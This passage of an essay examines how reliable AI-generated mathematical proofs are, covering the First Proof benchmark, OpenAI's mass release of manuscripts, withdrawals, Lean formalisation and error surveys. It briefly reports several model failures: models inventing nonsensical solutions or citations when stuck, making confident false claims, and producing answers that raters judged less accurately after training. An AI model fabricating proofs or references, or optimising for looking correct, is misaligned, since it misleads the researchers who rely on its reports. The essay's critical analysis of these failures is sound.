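Other constructions take more work. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, covers part of a large set of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. One result is that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. One way to prove such a claim is to give a finite set of points that can't be coloured this way with that many colours, and a program can check that. Aubrey de Grey did this for four colours in 2018, using 1,581 points.

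Another result on the list is a counterexample to periodic tiling in three dimensions, which is a shape whose copies can fill all of space, but never in a repeating pattern. Drawing part of the tiling wouldn't prove either property, because both are about infinite arrangements. So the reader has to trust or check a proof, even though the result is an explicit shape.

### Textbook, competition and research proofs

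Looking correct is the best evidence of being correct when the argument is a standard textbook one, because the statements are almost always true and a model has seen many sound proofs of them. The mathematician Aaron Pixton said in August 2025 that models could solve most algebraic geometry homework problems. In *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025), he also reported that they usually recited the standard definitions correctly, but after a follow-up question or two they confused different definitions and confidently made false claims.

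Such errors are likely when a question differs slightly from the standard one but the standard argument still seems to fit. The faulty induction about powers of ten is an example. An expert might waste a few minutes on it, but a student may learn it as a valid method and is unlikely to notice the problem alone. Pixton therefore advised extreme caution when reading what models write about an unfamiliar subject.

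A reader of a competition proof knows that the problem's statement is true or has a definite answer, and that a strong student could find a proof in a few hours. The reader can usually compare the proof with an official solution. The best trained provers now reach gold-medal standard, so a random attempt at an easier problem is probably right. The layout of a proof is still a poor guide to its hardest step, such as the claim that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky. But an error loses only a few points, and someone will mark the proof anyway.

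Research proofs have none of these advantages. The statement may be false, there is nothing to compare the proof with, and the argument can be very long. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, the first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. It was not formally verified until November 2026.

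A wrong research result can also introduce errors into other papers, because mathematicians cite theorems without rechecking the proofs. Looking correct is therefore not good enough in research, but it may be a reason to check a particular proof, since nobody can check them all.

### Flawed arguments as a source of ideas

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap in it. Heawood then used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and the method also contributed to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. A wrong proof can therefore be worth reading if the reader wants ideas rather than a finished result.

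This use depends on how long it takes to test an idea. If one in twenty ideas is good and each test takes ten minutes, finding a good one takes a little over three hours on average. If each test takes a week, finding a good one takes about five months, and a supply of attractive wrong ideas could do more harm than good.

In August 2025, Pixton found models useful for tasks whose results he could check quickly. He asked them for short Python programs to compute examples, and compared the output with small cases he had worked out by hand. He also asked them to find papers related to a question. Once, he suspected that for any connected graph there should be a natural space of polynomials whose dimension is the graph's number of spanning trees. A keyword search wouldn't have helped much, but a model suggested a few papers, and one contained exactly what he wanted. He warned against trusting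 the model's summaries of such papers because they often got details wrong.

Scientific American reports that in October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Erdős Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. It had been solved about twenty years earlier, and a language model found the reference. Confirming that a paper answers the question takes far less time than finding the paper.

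### First Proof

Benchmarks with answer keys are a poor measure of how well models do at research. A team of mathematicians started First Proof to test this directly. For the pilot round in February 2026, they chose ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published, and gave AI developers about a week to work on them before releasing the answers. In the organisers' own trials, publicly available models solved only two of the ten.

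The companies' internal systems did much better, but loose rules made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI's researchers gave their model some feedback from experts during the week, and several outside entries seemed to come from long conversations between a model and a mathematician. The organisers had ruled out human mathematical input because it obscures how much of a proof is the model's.

OpenAI at first thought six of its ten attempts were probably correct, but concluded that one of the six was wrong after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. The company had good reason to check its proofs and had experts to ask, yet it still judged a wrong proof to be probably correct.

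Google reported that its research agent Aletheia had solved six of ten problems. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a hostile blog post, quotes the company's explanation that it ran the agent on two different models and used a "best-of-2 evaluation", and that a majority of experts judged all six solutions correct. The post objects that people had to pick the better proof from each pair. This is a reasonable complaint about the score, because someone who gets two proofs and doesn't know which to believe is worse off than someone who gets one correct proof, but it isn't evidence that the chosen proofs were wrong. Google also said that the agent offered no solution to the other four problems, so the experts didn't have to refute wrong proofs of those.

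The second round, in June 2026, had ten new problems from a wider range of fields and stricter rules. The organisers tested only publicly available models. OpenAI was the only company that agreed to take part, along with three academic groups. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers (Howlett, 2026). They counted a proof as correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which is roughly what a journal means by "accept with minor revisions". Some answers were borderline, so the scores are ranges.

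ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. IMProofBench, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It was built around the same ChatGPT model but could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when that model could not make progress. Together, the four systems tested solved only six or seven problems, so the other three added little or nothing to IMProofBench's total.

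The successful proofs often relied on obscure references or on patient use of well-known techniques. In one case the model carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious. When a proof applies a standard method at great length, each step may look familiar, but there are many more places for an error.

When a basic model failed on an unsolved problem, it either said the problem was too hard or made up a nonsensical solution or citation. Developers respond by having other models check its work and push it to keep trying. This gets more problems solved, but saying a problem is too hard is often the honest answer. Unless the checkers are very good, pushing a model to continue after it says so will also produce more wrong proofs. According to Howlett, the systems did generate large amounts of garbage along with the good proofs, and sorting through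 it took a lot of work.

The best system scored six or seven out of ten, so somebody who believed every answer it gave would be wrong about a third of the time. The organisers also chose questions they knew how to answer. On questions without known answers, the success rate would probably be lower, and expert graders would have nothing to compare the proofs with.

### What mathematicians say about convincing errors

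Pixton explained in August 2025 why model-written proofs were so tiring to read. A human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, and an experienced reader looks there first. In a model's proof, the mistake could be in any line. One proof he saw treated odd and even values of a number n separately. The even case included the passing remark "Since n/2 is odd", which is false for n = 4, among many others.

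An assumption like this can make a false claim easy to prove. For example, if n is even and n/2 is odd, then n² = 4(n/2)² is four times an odd number, so 8 doesn't divide it. If the conclusion left out the assumption that n/2 is odd, it would be that 8 never divides the square of an even number, which is false because 8 divides 4² = 16. The algebra is right, and the false step is one short clause where a reader expects only routine work.

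Pixton also mentioned that several mathematicians had posted impressive AI proofs on social media that turned out to be wrong. He suspected that most people were worse at checking such proofs than they thought. This is a personal impression, but it fits the experiments in which human raters judged a model's answers less accurately after it was trained.

Some of these judgements soon became outdated. Pixton wrote that models weren't useful for finding mathematical errors in papers, and that it would be surprising if they were, since they made so many themselves. By October 2026, mathematicians were using GPT-6.1 Sol to check hundreds of papers for errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had argued in 2025 that contests with numerical answers overstated what models could do. But in September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which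 Buzzard had been working to formalise himself. He then predicted that "formalization of modern research being done on the fly" would follow.

Ordinary proofs have remained hard to check even as particular weaknesses of the models have disappeared. Klowden and Tao warned about flawless-looking blunders in 2026. In June of that year, Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

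### The results of autumn 2026

OpenAI's systems solved many open problems in the second half of 2026. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof of every result. It said finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September, also with a Lean proof.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company published Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more.

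A list of successes doesn't show how often a system fails, but OpenAI also gave the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of results, or about one group for every eleven problems. This rate is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős benchmark, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models, problems and budgets were different.

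#### Withdrawals and confirmations

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which can invalidate a proof without making it look any less competent. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on the same construction. One of the three, about certain eight-dimensional abelian varieties, claimed to prove a case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem.

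Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn for fatal errors, but others may have fatal errors that nobody has found. More than half of the manuscripts, including those three, have no Lean code. The *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes a note that accompanied the release: "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Xena's figure of 45%, or about 325 papers, includes every paper with any Lean code, while Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. The figures may differ because the first counts papers and the second counts results. They may also differ because some of the code covers only part of a paper, and a Lean proof of one lemma doesn't certify the theorem that depends on it.

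Some individual results have stronger confirmation. One manuscript gives a faster method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices, in which the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.25. Outside researchers have since proved this themselves. That is better evidence than a reader's approval, because a reader may miss a gap that someone writing a new proof would have to fill.

#### What the numbers imply

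The base-rate formula can show how good OpenAI's selection must have been. Suppose the model made one attempt at each of the 4,000 problems, and that the company's checks accepted every correct attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. To end up with 372 accepted groups, the numbers would have to be:

| False-positive rate of the checks | Correct groups | Wrong groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 181 | about 191 |
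| 1% | about 335 | about 37 |
| 0.1% | about 368 | about 4 |

With a false-positive rate of 5%, most of the release would be wrong. Roughly a third of the results had formal proofs, so about three-quarters of the rest would have to be wrong. That is hard to believe, because mathematicians were reading the most important results closely. A rate of 1% would leave a few dozen wrong groups. The record so far is not enough to rule that out, because most of these manuscripts are specialised and a normal journal review takes months.

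The calculation is simplified, since the model may have made many attempts at a problem or admitted failure on most of them. But it shows that the proofs can't have been selected mainly for convincing prose. To get a mostly correct collection from problems this hard, a developer needs checks that accept very few wrong proofs.

Later releases came with more formal checking and more outside help. The model found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves, on 18 October, and had a Lean version the next day. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October, along with others in computer science and physics. Readers no longer have to judge whether a theorem is true by how convincing its written proof is if it has a sound Lean proof, as the local smoothing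 conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis do.

### Errors in mathematicians' own papers

Mathematicians also publish wrong proofs, so perfection is the wrong standard for AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, reports on a search for errors in mathematics papers on the preprint site arXiv. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples. The researchers then had the counterexamples verified and sorted by severity.

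| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The wording allows an exception, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

About one paper in seventeen from the earlier period had a serious error in a main theorem. Nearly two-thirds had some kind of exception, though many of these were cases an experienced reader would exclude automatically, such as an empty set or a zero.

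The survey is a good baseline for false theorems but not for invalid proofs, because a true theorem with a bad proof has no counterexample to find. The rate of flawed proofs could therefore be well above 6%. On the other hand, some reported counterexamples may be mistaken, like the one MiniMax's second judge invented for the number 9, although the verification step should have removed most of these.

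The drop from 5.9% to 1.5% is based on small numbers. The first figure represents 39 papers in the earlier group and the second represents two in the later one, which would have had about eight at the earlier rate. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already checked their papers with an AI and fixed what it found. More than a quarter of the later papers acknowledged some use of AI.

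He also suggests a second explanation, that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, in which case part of the improvement isn't real. The same problem occurs when a verifier and a policy share a blind spot, but here it would arise without training against the verifier. Experts could help separate the two explanations by looking for errors in a sample of papers that passed the AI check.

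The 6% comes from a deliberate search of every paper, while the three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only what OpenAI and its readers had noticed by then, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's manuscripts are more reliable than people's papers. Running the same search on the 722 manuscripts would give a fairer comparison, though an OpenAI model might not be the best choice for that search.

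### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after it survives discussion and use, not because it has a proof on paper. They pointed out that mathematicians explain a proof to colleagues, look for simpler versions, and use the theorem in other work. The three were objecting to plans to verify computer programs with formal proofs, which they expected to be so long and dull that nobody would read or discuss them.

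The objection also applies to AI mathematics. Nobody will explain 17 million lines of Lean code to a colleague, and 722 manuscripts released in one day are more than any community can absorb quickly. By this argument, mathematicians shouldn't be as confident in these results as in established theorems until the community has absorbed them.

One reply is that formal checking still relies on a social process, but only to judge the statement of the theorem and the kernel, the program that checks the proof. The same few kernels check every Lean proof, so they get far more scrutiny than any single long argument would. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea of a formal proof is "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture".

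The classification of finite simple groups gives some support to both sides. Many mathematicians contributed to its proof, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had fully understood it. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification and said it had found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so mathematicians had been right to trust the theorem. But decades of reading and use had not removed the errors, and a program that checked every step found them.

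The reply is convincing about whether a theorem is true, but De Millo and his colleagues also cared about how mathematicians come to understand and use theorems. OpenAI seems to accept this part of their objection. On 26 October it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to work through them.
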